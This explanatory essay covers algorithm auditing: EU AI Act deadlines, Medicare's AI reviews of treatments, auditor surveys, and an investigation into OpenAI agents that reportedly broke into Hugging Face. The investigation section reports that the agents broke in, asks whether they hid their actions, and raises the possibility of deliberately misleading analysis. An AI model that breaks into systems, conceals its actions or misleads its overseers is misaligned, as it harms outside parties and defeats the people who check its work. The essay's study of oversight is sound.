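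When lawmakers passed the Act in 2024, they set most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Medicare's spending reviews

Governments also have to check their own algorithms, and many begin by listing them, although even a complete list would not show whether the algorithms work. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest list included a record number of tools.

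Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a more contentious use of AI in January 2026. In six states, private technology companies use it to check whether certain treatments, such as knee surgery for arthritis, are necessary before Medicare pays for them. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. The government says the reviews target treatments prone to waste and fraud, that licensed clinicians make any decision to refuse payment, and that the companies' pay also depends on the quality of their reviews.

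Critics, including some members of Congress and doctors' groups, objected that the payments reward companies for refusing care. The savings can't settle this dispute, because if the companies refuse 200 operations that cost $10,000 each, Medicare saves $2 million whether or not the patients needed them. Successful appeals would reveal some mistakes, but not those affecting patients who gave up. The government could learn more by comparing patients' health in the six states with that of similar patients elsewhere, and by having independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests without being told they were refused.

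### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, describes the conditions of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions included which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help.

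OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, when almost all the records the investigators read were made.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers had no access either. They could ask OpenAI for data but not retrieve it themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they described the gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300. They tested how complete the new set was by tracing a random sample of the agents' messages, and concluded that it covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

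Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they used AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the break-in. METR reports that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that it can't rule out deliberately misleading analysis.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the report mentions every other removal important to its conclusions. Readers have to rely on this statement because they can't check the deleted passages themselves.

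METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

By contrast, pymetrics had agreed that it could not edit, restrict or veto the hiring study. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that their results may discourage other companies from sharing data. Researchers with full control over what they publish may still lose access if they report something embarrassing.

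A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR itself had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least review companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had earlier said in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

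### What auditors report about their work

People who audit algorithms have described similar problems with access. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten of its leaders. They recommended that the law require independent audits and publication of their main findings, and that auditors themselves be evaluated and perhaps accredited.

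In 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues published interviews with 16 people who worked with New York's law. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Gerchick and colleagues add that some auditors feared the law was loose enough to let dishonest firms pick the data that gave the best results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also identified problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data, although their firm sells software that helps employers comply with the law.

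Victor Ojewale and colleagues later interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed several hundred tools. They found many tools for evaluating models, but few for discovering harms or for making companies act on the results. These samples are small, and there is no complete register of auditors from which to draw a representative sample. The complaints about access are still credible, because published audits have the gaps one would expect if auditors couldn't get the data.

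### Paying, accrediting and protecting auditors

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak audit to make a system look trustworthy. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to go along with this. New York's rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay the firms that measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80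 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an algorithm's effect on people's lives. But a city could assign bias auditors in the same way and have a second firm recalculate some of the ratios from the original records.

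Financial auditing offers a model for accreditation. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. Congress also banned these auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, so these rules reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

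Accreditation is only as useful as the standard auditors apply. An accredited auditor who followed New York's rules would calculate every ratio correctly but still not know whether the tool picked good workers. Accreditation could even make audit-washing worse by giving more authority to audits that don't check whether a tool achieves its purpose.

Auditors who work without a company's permission need legal protection more than accreditation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour, under which companies could not sue or ban people for good-faith research that follows agreed rules on privacy and security. This would protect researchers who can already reach a system, but wouldn't give anyone access to an employer's private records.

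Employers might publish more honest audits if they had some protection from liability. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for results they publish under New York's law. Complete immunity would leave applicants with no remedy for discrimination that an audit reveals. A narrower rule could give employers a few months to correct problems they report themselves, while letting applicants sue over any harm already caused.
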